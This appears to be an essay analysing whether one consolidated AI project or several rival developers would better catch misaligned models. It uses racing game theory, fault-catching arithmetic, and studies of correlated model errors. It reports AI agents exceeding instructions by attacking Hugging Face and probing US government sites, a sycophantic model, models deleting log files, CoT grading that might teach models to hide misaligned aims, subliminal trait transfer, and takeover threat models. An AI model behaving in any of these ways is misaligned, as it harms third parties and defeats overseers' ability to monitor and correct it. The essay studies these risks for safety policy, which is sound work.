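The case for a single project depends on how much testing companies skip because they fear their competitors. If they would skip most of it anyway, to save money or meet a launch date, merging them would do little to help find misaligned models. Game theory can suggest when fear of a competitor should make a developer careless, and the behavior of AI companies in 2025 and 2026 gives some idea of how often it does.

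### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a game in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's level of safety.

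Each team's payoff depends on how the race ends:

- It gets 1 if its own AI succeeds.
- It gets 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds.
- It gets 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it.

The number e measures the enmity between the teams. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.5, both teams know this, and the enmity is 0.5. If A takes every precaution, its score is −0.2. B can beat that with a safety level just under 0.7, which gives it an expected payoff of almost 0.7. Letting A win would give B only 0.5, so B skips some precautions. A then has to skip some too to stay ahead, and B skips more in response.

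The teams stop undercutting each other when A's safety has fallen to 0.6. A's score is now 0.2, and B could beat it only with a safety level below 0.3, which would give B a payoff below 0.3. If B lets A win, it gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it no longer gains by undercutting. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither team can do better by changing its own choice. A wins the race, with a 40% chance of disaster. Racing leaves both teams worse off, since if both had taken every precaution, A would have got 1 instead of 0.6, and B 0.5 instead of 0.3.

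In general, if Δ is the gap between the two best teams' capabilities and e is the enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is at least as large as e. In the example, the chance of disaster would be 80% with a gap of 0.1, while A would take every precaution with a gap of 0.5.

If A and B merged, the new project would have no rival, so it would choose s = 1 and never cause a disaster. This result strongly favours a single project, but it depends on assuming that full precautions always work and that a lone team has no other reason to skimp on them. A real project would have a budget and a launch date, and nobody would know which precautions were enough.

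### More teams, more hostility and more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than haste, so a team gains little by skimping. The risk also depends on what the teams know. If they know nobody's capability, even their own, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en) when µ is less than en, and zero otherwise. With µ = 1, an enmity of 0.5 and five teams, that is 1 − 1/2.5, or 60%. Armstrong and colleagues give longer formulas for the other cases, which produce these chances of disaster at the same enmity:

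| Whose capability a team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams usually make things worse, and so does more enmity between teams. But extra teams can help when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Strong teams then expect to win without taking risks, so only weak teams skimp on safety. A weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which is less likely with five teams than with two.

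In the table, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. Once teams know their own, learning about their rivals can reduce the risk or increase it. AI companies are between the last two rows, because published test scores show how close their released models are, while their unreleased models are mostly hidden. The percentages are only illustrative, but the pattern gives some support to confidential inspection, because an evaluator who finds a fault could tell the public about it without telling competitors how close they are to the leader.

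The game also applies to teams inside one project. If A and B were departments with an enmity of 0.1, the gap of 0.3 would be more than enough for A to take every precaution, and they would cut corners only if they were nearly level. A merger would therefore reduce racing if staff cared less about which department won. But if the project hired two companies and promised the winner a large contract, the enmity might hardly fall. Armstrong and colleagues thought merging was the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. They also suggested lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims, all of which separate companies could do.

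### A competitor who is slightly behind

In the 2013 game, a wider gap always makes the leader safer when everyone's capability is public. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) got a different result by letting the competitors wait. In its game, two states learn more about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can wait to learn more, deploy a powerful version, or deploy a weaker but safer one.

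If the two states are only moderately hostile, or one is far behind, the laggard uses a risky version only if it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. But if they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it may use a risky version while still behind, because cutting corners is its only chance of winning. In that case, catching up lowers the risk.

If the leading companies merged, a capable, hostile competitor left outside might take more risks. Inspectors probably shouldn't spend all their time on the leader, because a company a few months behind may have more reason to skip a test.

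Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the risk. For example, a company with a better monitor for its AI agents might give them access to systems it would previously have kept closed, and the extra access could do more harm than the monitor prevents. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements reduce the risk, and the states reach that level sooner when they are more hostile.

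### What the games leave out

In both games, developers choose how safe to be and know what they have chosen, whereas misalignment has to be discovered. Team B in the example can compete with A, but it can't test A's AI, notice that the AI deletes log files or hire an engineer whose managers at A ignored her. Someone who favours rivalry could therefore accept every formula in *Racing to the Precipice* and still object that the game leaves out the main benefit of having rivals.

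The games also end with one decisive success or one disaster. Real AI companies have so far released new models every few months, and the faults have been survivable. A company that cuts corners may lose customers or staff before the next release, and its competitors can learn from its mistake. These effects should make racing less dangerous than in the games, at least until a model can do irreparable damage.

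The games also can't show how many faults a company misses when it tests less. A company that cuts its tests from eight weeks to four might miss almost no additional faults, or it might drop the one experiment that would have explained the log deletions.

### Shorter tests and a flattering chatbot

The most direct report of racing in this period came in April 2025, when the Financial Times wrote that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from months. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, which suggests that tests lasting days could miss them. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

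This looks like racing, though the evidence comes from anonymous sources and automation may explain some of the change. A single project could also shorten its tests if its leaders had promised a model by a certain date, but they could move the date more easily than a company with rivals could.

Later that month OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them far too readily. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI says it went ahead because its other tests looked good and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

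This was probably ordinary haste. OpenAI had a weak warning from people and reassuring numbers, and it trusted the numbers. A project without competitors could easily do the same, particularly if it judged its models by how much users liked them.

Another episode from 2025 is harder to classify. That summer, OpenAI indefinitely delayed a model that anyone would be able to download, saying it needed more safety work. According to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*, the Chinese company Moonshot had unveiled its large Kimi K2 model hours earlier. Competition didn't force OpenAI to release its model, perhaps because a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

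In December Altman declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Delays Products Amid Competitive Pressure* reports that OpenAI was delaying some other products as Google and Anthropic became stronger competitors. OpenAI was clearly under pressure, but it responded by moving effort from one product to another, and we can infer little from that about whether it tested any of them less.

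### Promises that depend on competitors

Changes to safety policies are clearer evidence of racing, because a single project would have no competitors to cite. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which sets its safeguards for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

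Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic based its argument on what would happen if one developer paused to put safety measures in place. Team A faces almost exactly this problem in the game.

Still, a company can weaken a promise without skipping a test, and it may behave better than its new policy requires. Anthropic, for example, paused some training that summer.

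### OpenAI stops twice

The main evidence that a developer can stop despite competition is OpenAI's response to the attack on Hugging Face, which it describes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any task where they could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results on tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

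OpenAI said that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. Monitoring now takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. A competitor with weaker monitoring could spend that computing power on research, so OpenAI has a reason to cut back on monitoring. A single project would need the same computing power for monitoring but would have no competitor to fall behind.

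The summer pause delayed OpenAI's biggest training run, but Fortune (2026) reported that smaller runs, other research and work on customer products continued. In mid-August, according to another Fortune report (2026), OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025.

A second pause followed in September. On the 25th OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company paused training of its latest models within hours. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. Three days later it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns from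 its own researchers. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against the model's unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI may have given up less by stopping in September than it would have at another time. Earlier that month, it was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Pausing a large training run could have freed some chips for paying customers. OpenAI also had political reasons to look careful, since AI executives were due at the White House on 29 September. But these motives don't explain the specific objection to GPT-6.1 Astra, a model OpenAI had already built and might have sold.

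The pauses are good evidence that a company with strong rivals can act on an obvious danger, but weaker evidence that it can act on a doubtful warning. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company in July, and in September OpenAI was warning federal agencies about its agents' conduct. A less obvious sign, such as three deleted log files, would have been much easier to ignore. The GPT-6.1 decision is more encouraging because OpenAI acted on its researchers' doubts before it released the model.

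### Does one pause lead to another?

In the 2013 game, a leader that stops alone lets the next team win. Real companies might follow each other's example, but the events of 2026 don't show that they do. In mid-August, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about two weeks later, the company revealed it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own.

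Both companies therefore stopped some training that summer, but each had its own reasons. Anthropic disclosed its pause late. A pause can't ease the pressure on a competitor that doesn't know about it, so secrecy loses much of the benefit.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that a company could limit its losses by announcing a pause, moving its researchers to alignment and product work, and resuming training if its competitors didn't stop too. The companies wouldn't have to agree on a definition of a pause in advance. Irving doubts that it would be easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing, which companies rarely do.

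The best example of a company slowing down without an obvious emergency came in November, when Anthropic delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

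The game predicts this for a leader that can give up some of its lead. If Anthropic was three months ahead, it used half its lead on safety. That might be long enough to find out why a model deletes log files, but the company couldn't take that long several times a year and stay ahead. Amodei says that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real", though he thinks the race to the top can counteract it.

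A single project's clearest advantage is still that its leaders could choose to take six months instead of six weeks. Their choice would depend on who they answer to. In the week of OpenAI's September pause, President Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, and agreed to share information on AI dangers. Condon reports that Trump later told journalists the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and that it was well ahead of China and would stay there. The head of an American national project might have found it harder to stop that week than Altman did.

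## Does adding developers add checks or add risks? The arithmetic

Even if competition never led a company to cut a test short, five developers might still be more dangerous than one, because any of them could make a disastrous mistake. But they could also catch each other's mistakes. Readers of Hadshar and Davidson's note for Forethought argued on LessWrong about which effect is larger. They used few numbers, but simple arithmetic shows what would have to be true for each side to be right.

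### Drawing from an urn

Aaron Scher, who later led MIRI's proposal to halt progress towards superintelligence, made the case against more developers. He compared building an AGI to drawing from an urn that contains both aligned and misaligned AIs. More projects mean more draws, which raises the chance that somebody draws a misaligned one. The argument applies the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which is roughly that a civilisation that keeps inventing things may eventually invent something that destroys it.

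Scher's point holds even without racing, but racing would make this worse, because hurried developers draw more often and put more bad balls in the urn. He also thinks a misaligned AGI would do more harm than an aligned one would do good. He doubts that an aligned AGI would help much if another developer built a misaligned one three months later. He would therefore draw as seldom as possible, inspect each ball carefully, and use any aligned AI for alignment research before drawing again.

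This is an argument for training fewer dangerous models, whoever trains them. A single project that trained five such models in a row and learned nothing in between would run the same risk as five developers training one each.

### The unilateralist's curse

The urn argument resembles the unilateralist's curse, but Scher distinguished the two. The curse arises when several people can each take an action alone and disagree about whether it is wise, so the most optimistic person determines whether it happens. Suppose five developers consider the same training method, which is too dangerous to use, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one uses it is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

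Developers could reduce this danger by sharing their evidence or agreeing to follow the majority. Requiring unanimity would be stricter still. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026), which models how companies choose projects, found that groups that decide unanimously are more cautious than polyarchies, in which one member's approval is enough. Rival developers without common rules are a polyarchy in this sense.

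In the urn argument, the developers may agree about everything. All five could correctly believe that a training run has a 5% chance of producing a misaligned AI and think the risk worth taking. Discussing it wouldn't make the five risks smaller. To reduce the danger, they would have to train fewer models, train them more safely, or catch any misaligned one in time.

Scher also used numbers, which he said were made up, to illustrate the worry that several companies would be easier to steal from than one. He imagined a 50% chance of stealing a single project's model. With three companies, thieves might have to divide their efforts, which could cut their chance to 33% at each, but the chance of at least one theft would still be 70%. By the same reasoning, three companies would be as secure as the single project only if the chance at each fell to about 21%.

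### One good apple

Hadshar replied that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment. She didn't think it was obvious that going from one project to two or three would be harmful. She was more worried about a misaligned AI that had no equal than about one surrounded by powerful aligned systems.

Davidson went further. Scher had in effect argued that one bad apple spoils the bunch, and Davidson answered that it was also plausible that "one good apple saves the bunch". He thought a single responsible developer could change what all the others do in any of these ways:

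- It could find a solution to alignment that keeps working as models improve, and share it.
- It could provide compelling experimental evidence that standard training methods produce AIs that seek power.
- It could develop practices for training more capable models that are both safe and commercially viable.

Scher estimated a 75%, 30% and 20% chance that these, if they happened, would meaningfully change the risk of catastrophe. He doubted that a company would give a valuable alignment method to its competitors. Experimental evidence might persuade the leading developers to stop, but he thought this could gain only one to three years before others caught up. He would call it centralisation if a government made everyone stop, though that wouldn't meet the Forethought note's definition.

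Davidson replied that a company could keep its alignment method secret and still use its aligned AI to test whether other companies' models were aligned. The company might also win customers by proving that its own AI was safe. Scher expected fewer than 500 people, and perhaps nobody, to be able to check such a proof. Davidson thought that most people could defer to a regulator or a government testing institute, as they do with other complicated safety claims. That seems reasonable if the institute has some of the few people who can check the proof.

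Davidson was most confident about experimental evidence. If researchers caught models scheming by default, he expected every project to do far more to look for scheming. He thought such evidence would be meaningfully less likely to appear if only one of the top five developers, chosen at random, stayed open. This made Scher somewhat more optimistic, though he still expected the evidence to be murky and people to disagree about what it meant.

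Events in the summer of 2026 partly support Davidson. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training and Amodei cited the attack as a reason for the whole industry to slow down. But this evidence came from an accident that hurt another company, which is a much worse way to learn than a careful experiment.

Another of Davidson's comparisons shows where he and Scher disagree. He would expect better odds from five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than from one project with a 40% chance of solving it. With five projects, the result depends on whether two aligned AIs can protect the world from three that may be misaligned. Davidson is right if they can do so more than 40% of the time. If a single misaligned AI is always fatal, the five projects fail and the single project is better.

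Davidson thought the good apple would win by a large margin given AI's capabilities at the time and over the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once superhuman AI could design weapons that could end the world.

### Five developers with a 5% risk each

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose each developer's model has a 5% chance of containing a dangerous hidden fault, independently of the others, and any fault that nobody catches causes a disaster. With one developer and no checks, the chance of disaster is 5%. With five developers who never examine each other's models, it is 1 − 0.95^5, or 22.6%.

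Now suppose each rival has a 30% chance of catching a fault in another developer's model, again independently, and the faulty developer always stops in time. One rival misses a fault 70% of the time, and all four miss it 0.7^4 = 24% of the time. Each developer's chance of an uncaught fault falls from 5% to 1.2%. Across all five developers, the total chance of disaster is 5.9%, slightly worse than with one developer. If each rival catches 40% of faults, the total falls to 3.2%, better than with one.

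In general, for n developers, a fault rate p and a catch rate c, the chance of disaster is

R = 1 − [1 − p(1 − c)^(n−1)]^n

The five developers match the single one when each rival catches about 33% of faults. This break-even point stays between 32% and 33% if the assumed fault rate of 5% is changed to anything from 1% to 20%, because a higher rate makes both arrangements riskier.

The result depends on whether rivals have a higher fault rate than a single project would. If racing doubles their rate to 10% while the single project's stays at 5%, each rival has to catch about 43% of faults for the five to be as safe as the single project. A catch rate of 40%, which was enough when both rates were 5%, now leaves a 6.3% chance of disaster.

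Faults that nobody can see matter even more. Suppose 30% of faults are invisible to every rival, perhaps because all the developers use the same kind of test, and each rival catches 40% of the rest. At the original 5% fault rate, the chance of disaster rises from 3.2% to 9.4%. Even if the rivals caught every visible fault, it would still be 7.3%. Once more than about a fifth of faults are invisible to everyone, five developers in this example are riskier than one, even if they catch all the visible faults.

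Shared causes of faults are different from shared blind spots. If a common training method made all five models faulty or all five sound, the chance of disaster without checks would be 5% rather than 22.6%, because there would be only one independent draw instead of five. Rivals might then be much worse at catching the fault, since they would be comparing a faulty model with their own faulty models.

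### Two developers or six?

In 2025 Scher and Davidson returned to their argument. Companies had released models that blatantly lied, and many customers, including Scher, had switched to them because they were so capable. Scher took this as small to medium evidence that customers won't force companies to be careful. Davidson agreed, but thought a government-led project would by default be little better. He had also become more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but he also thought two were probably better than six.

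The simplest version of the example can't produce this ranking. If each rival catches 40% of faults, two developers are worse than one, because each has only one rival to check it. To break even with one developer, each rival would have to catch about 49%. But at any catch rate high enough for two developers to beat one, six do better still.

The ranking makes sense if some faults are invisible to everyone. These are the chances of disaster under three assumptions, with a 5% fault rate throughout:

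| Developers | Nobody checks | Each rival catches 40% of faults | 20% of faults are invisible; each rival catches 70% of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| 6 | 26.5% | 2.3% | 5.9% |

In the last column, the second and third developers add useful checks. Rivals already catch nearly all the visible faults before there are six developers, so the newcomers mostly add invisible ones. Racing could also produce Davidson's ranking if six developers raced much harder than two. The exact numbers mean little, but the best number of developers is quite possibly more than one and fewer than the world has now.

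### When nobody acts on a warning

The example assumes that a developer always stops when a rival finds a fault. If each rival catches 40% of faults but developers act on only half of those caught, the chance of disaster with five developers is 13.3%. To do as well as a single developer, the five would have to act on about 91% of the faults caught, and on about 80% even if rivals caught every fault.

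This standard is demanding. A company may well stop after its agents attack somebody, but it might not stop because a competitor reports that its model deleted three log files, since it may suspect the competitor of trying to delay it. The single project avoids this problem only because it receives no warnings in the example.

Stopping is harder still if the companies will only stop together. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) calculates when it is worthwhile to accept an agreement that any party can veto. If there are n parties and each of the others accepts with probability q, they all accept with probability q^(n−1). A party then benefits from accepting only if b × q^(n−1) is at least s, where b is what it gains if the agreement passes and s is what it can secure by vetoing. If q is one half, the agreement has to be worth at least twice as much as the veto with two companies, and 16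 times as much with five. The calculation assumes that the companies decide independently, so talking to each other could make agreement much easier.

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) also found that smaller groups cooperate better, all else equal. In its model, one member's contribution to success approaches zero as the group becomes very large. This is a stronger objection to relying on one company's pause to persuade everyone else than to relying on the good apple. Davidson's responsible developer contributes a discovery, which doesn't lose its value when more companies use it.

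### Can good AIs stop a bad one?

The assumption that any uncaught fault causes a disaster favours the single project even more. If disaster required all five models to be faulty, and the faults were independent, the chance would be 0.05^5, or one in 3.2 million. The real chance is presumably between this and 22.6%, and depends on whether attack is easier than defence.

Scher thinks it is. People die easily and can't be restored from a copy, and he expects an AI could gain control by threatening a fairly small number of them. He points out that assassins have killed 8% of US presidents in office, and that biotechnology and autonomous weapons seem to favour the attacker. He also rejects the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that aligned AIs could keep their share of power by copying whatever strategy a misaligned AI used to gain it. He grants that killing all humans would be hard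 with current technology and that some defences would work, but most of those defences involve central control, such as deciding who may use advanced computing power.

These are mostly intuitions, as Scher says. The figure for presidents shows that a determined attacker sometimes gets past good protection, but the country survived each assassination. We can infer little from that figure about a contest in which the defenders also have advanced AI.

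Suppose a fault in a single project's model is always disastrous, because no other AI is strong enough to resist it, but with several developers, aligned AIs can contain some faulty models. If they contain about 80% of them, five developers are as safe as one even if nobody catches any faults beforehand. If each rival also catches 30% of faults beforehand, the aligned AIs need to contain only 15% of the faulty models that remain.

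Scher later gave a reason to expect less than 80%. He thinks superintelligent AI could bring about a century of technological progress in five years, including many lethal inventions, and the defenders would have to deal with every one. With a 95% chance against each of ten such inventions, they would survive all ten only 60% of the time. That wouldn't be enough on its own, but if each rival also caught 30% of faults, the chance of disaster with five developers would be 2.4%, about half the single project's 5%. So someone who accepts much of Scher's pessimism could still prefer rivals, though anyone who thinks defence is nearly hopeless has to rely on catching the fault first.

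### If the single project checks itself

The comparison so far has unfairly given the single project no checks. Suppose the five developers merge, one team trains the model, and the other four try to find its faults. If each of the four catches 30%, as before, the chance of disaster is 5% × 0.7^4, or 1.2%, compared with 5.9% for five separate developers with the same catch rate. When the checkers are equally good, the single project has a much lower risk because only one model can go wrong.

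The project could do well even if its inside teams were much worse than rivals at catching faults. It would match five companies whose rivals each catch 40% of faults if each of its four teams caught only about 11%. This is the best argument from the arithmetic for a single project with several teams inside it.

But that figure assumes the teams miss different faults. If they use the same monitoring software and read the same internal reports, they may all miss the same ones, and four teams would catch no more than one. That one team would have to catch 36% of faults by itself. The teams would also have to be free to report what they found, and their managers would have to listen.

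Companies also check their own models, so a fair comparison has to include those checks. If every developer, including the single project, caught 36% of its own faults before anyone else looked, the break-even rate for rivals would still be about 33%. Internal checks therefore favor the single project only if its checks are better than a company's. They might be, since the project would have more time and could assign the former rivals' experts to the work. But it is unclear whether those experts found different faults when they worked for rivals, and whether they would still do so once they shared an employer.

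## Whether rival developers fail in different ways

Experts at five companies are a better safeguard than experts at one only if they miss different things. Software engineers have faced a similar problem. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), one of them first proposed N-version programming in 1978. In this method, separate teams write their own versions of a critical program, and a vote among the versions' outputs decides each answer.

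### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

If two programs fail independently, and each fails once in a thousand runs, they will fail together only once in a million. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs do fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and told them not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

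The students' programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. If they had failed independently, two or more should have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often, and on two tests eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and in the first analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities. For example, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true once a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working independently make the same mistakes there. They also suggest that testing may remove individual slips and leave the misunderstandings that many people share. If this is true of AI,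 the faults that one company's tests miss are the ones a rival is most likely to miss too.

Comparing the programs would still have caught many of the failures. From the published counts, about 80% of the individual failures happened on tests that the other 26 programs all passed, although one poor program accounts for half of all the failures. No more than eight programs ever failed the same test, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right every time. Knight and Leveson concluded that using several versions may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, but they did not conclude that it is useless. They tested only one small problem, and most of their programmers were inexperienced.

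It would be hard to determine through more testing whether rival developers' AI systems fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence when systems must be extremely reliable. The failures that matter would be too rare to count.

### Language models that share wrong answers

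*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the same ordinary mistakes. It used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and of 71 models to another 14,042. Among the 349 models, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among the 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% at random.

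Models can agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict because a well-written wrong answer misleads all of them. But that doesn't explain why some pairs are so much more alike than others. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues found no public statement of any connection between them.

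More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same with a different measure, which they call CAPA. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given how accurate they are:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

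Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were otherwise unrelated, both would be right 64% of the time and both would pick the same wrong option 1.3% of the time, so they would agree on 65.3% of questions. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A score of 0 means they agree no more than chance predicts, and 1 is the maximum. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

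Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. The average CAPA, a measure of how similar models' mistakes are, rose strongly with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the rise. This weakens the case for rivals, because the developers best able to check a frontier model are those with the most capable models of their own.

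It also affects companies that use one model to grade another. When a large Qwen model from Alibaba graded written answers, it marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of those from one of Meta's Llama models. But the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen's 41%.

### How much is a panel of models worth?

Studies from 2026 suggest that adding models to a panel soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The value of such a panel depends on the average correlation φ between its members' errors. With k members, it is worth

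k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. At that correlation, no number of extra models could bring the total above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, which would have happened less than once if they had erred independently. Some of the questions are ambiguous, so the models may at times have shared a sensible reading that most people rejected. But human raters scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure, across three sets of questions.

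Mistakes that every model makes matter most, because no rival could point them out. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. Every model failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% that the correlations between pairs would predict. A developer that compared rivals' models only in pairs could therefore underestimate how often they all fail together.

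Chen's smaller test of 15 models gives a rough idea of the share of faults that nobody would see. On a mix of older benchmarks, the best model got 7.7% of the questions wrong, and all 15 models got the same 3.3% wrong, so about 43% of the best model's mistakes were on questions that every other model also missed. On a harder set, the share was 20%. In the earlier arithmetic, five developers became riskier than one once about a fifth of faults were invisible to everyone. The comparison is loose because these shares come from only 16 and 6 questions. Also, models that are all wrong in different ways would disagree, which might make somebody look more closely.

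The similarity between two models also depends on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions and found a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of Claude and Gemini, the main models of Anthropic and Google. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Yet *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, while the weaker models in the same test averaged 0.90. A correlation measured on one kind of task may therefore not hold for deception or sabotage.

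### Why the models are alike

Shared ownership explains little of why models make the same mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' larger group, two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies, and in the smaller group the difference was 2 points. A shared architecture, the basic design of the network, added about 8 points in the larger group. These effects are small compared with the gap between 42% and 13%, so most of the resemblance must come from something that separate companies have in common.

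Models from rival developers may resemble each other because every developer draws on much the same internet for training data. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that larger models become more alike in their preferences as well as their answers, and suggests that pre-training data may be a main cause. Later training may add to the effect. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similarity was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. They also looked at Mamba, an alternative architecture, and thought that switching to it might not be enough to make models differ.

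Developers also tune their models against the same benchmarks, so a weakness that the benchmarks don't cover can remain in every developer's models. Scientists who move to a rival may also bring along the testing methods that missed a fault at their old company. None of these studies measured how much this matters.

OpenAI and Anthropic have separately made the same mistake in training, accidentally letting the AI graders that score a model see its chain of thought. Both try to prevent this because a model penalized for what it writes there may learn to leave out its real reasons. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that this happened in some of the training of recent OpenAI models and in 8% of training episodes for three Anthropic models, including Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally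 trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* adds that this was at least the second such incident at Anthropic.

OpenAI found its own mistake by building software to search for it. Redwood's reviewer thought OpenAI's follow-up tests removed about 80% of the extra concern, but still saw perhaps a 3% chance that the affected models had learned not to mention misaligned aims or other worrying things. If they had, anyone relying on chains of thought could have missed the same warning at both companies.

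### Traits that pass through numbers

Models may also become alike because one learns from another's output. A developer might train on text from a rival's model deliberately, to save money, or by accident, because AI now writes so much of the text on the internet. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that even careful filtering of such text may not keep out unwanted traits.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls, then ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and use the rest to train a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model. The student often starts naming the owl as its favourite animal, though the replies it was trained on contained only numbers. Cloud and colleagues concluded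 that this effect, called subliminal learning, requires a teacher and student built from the same base model. That would be reassuring for rival developers, since each company pre-trains its own.

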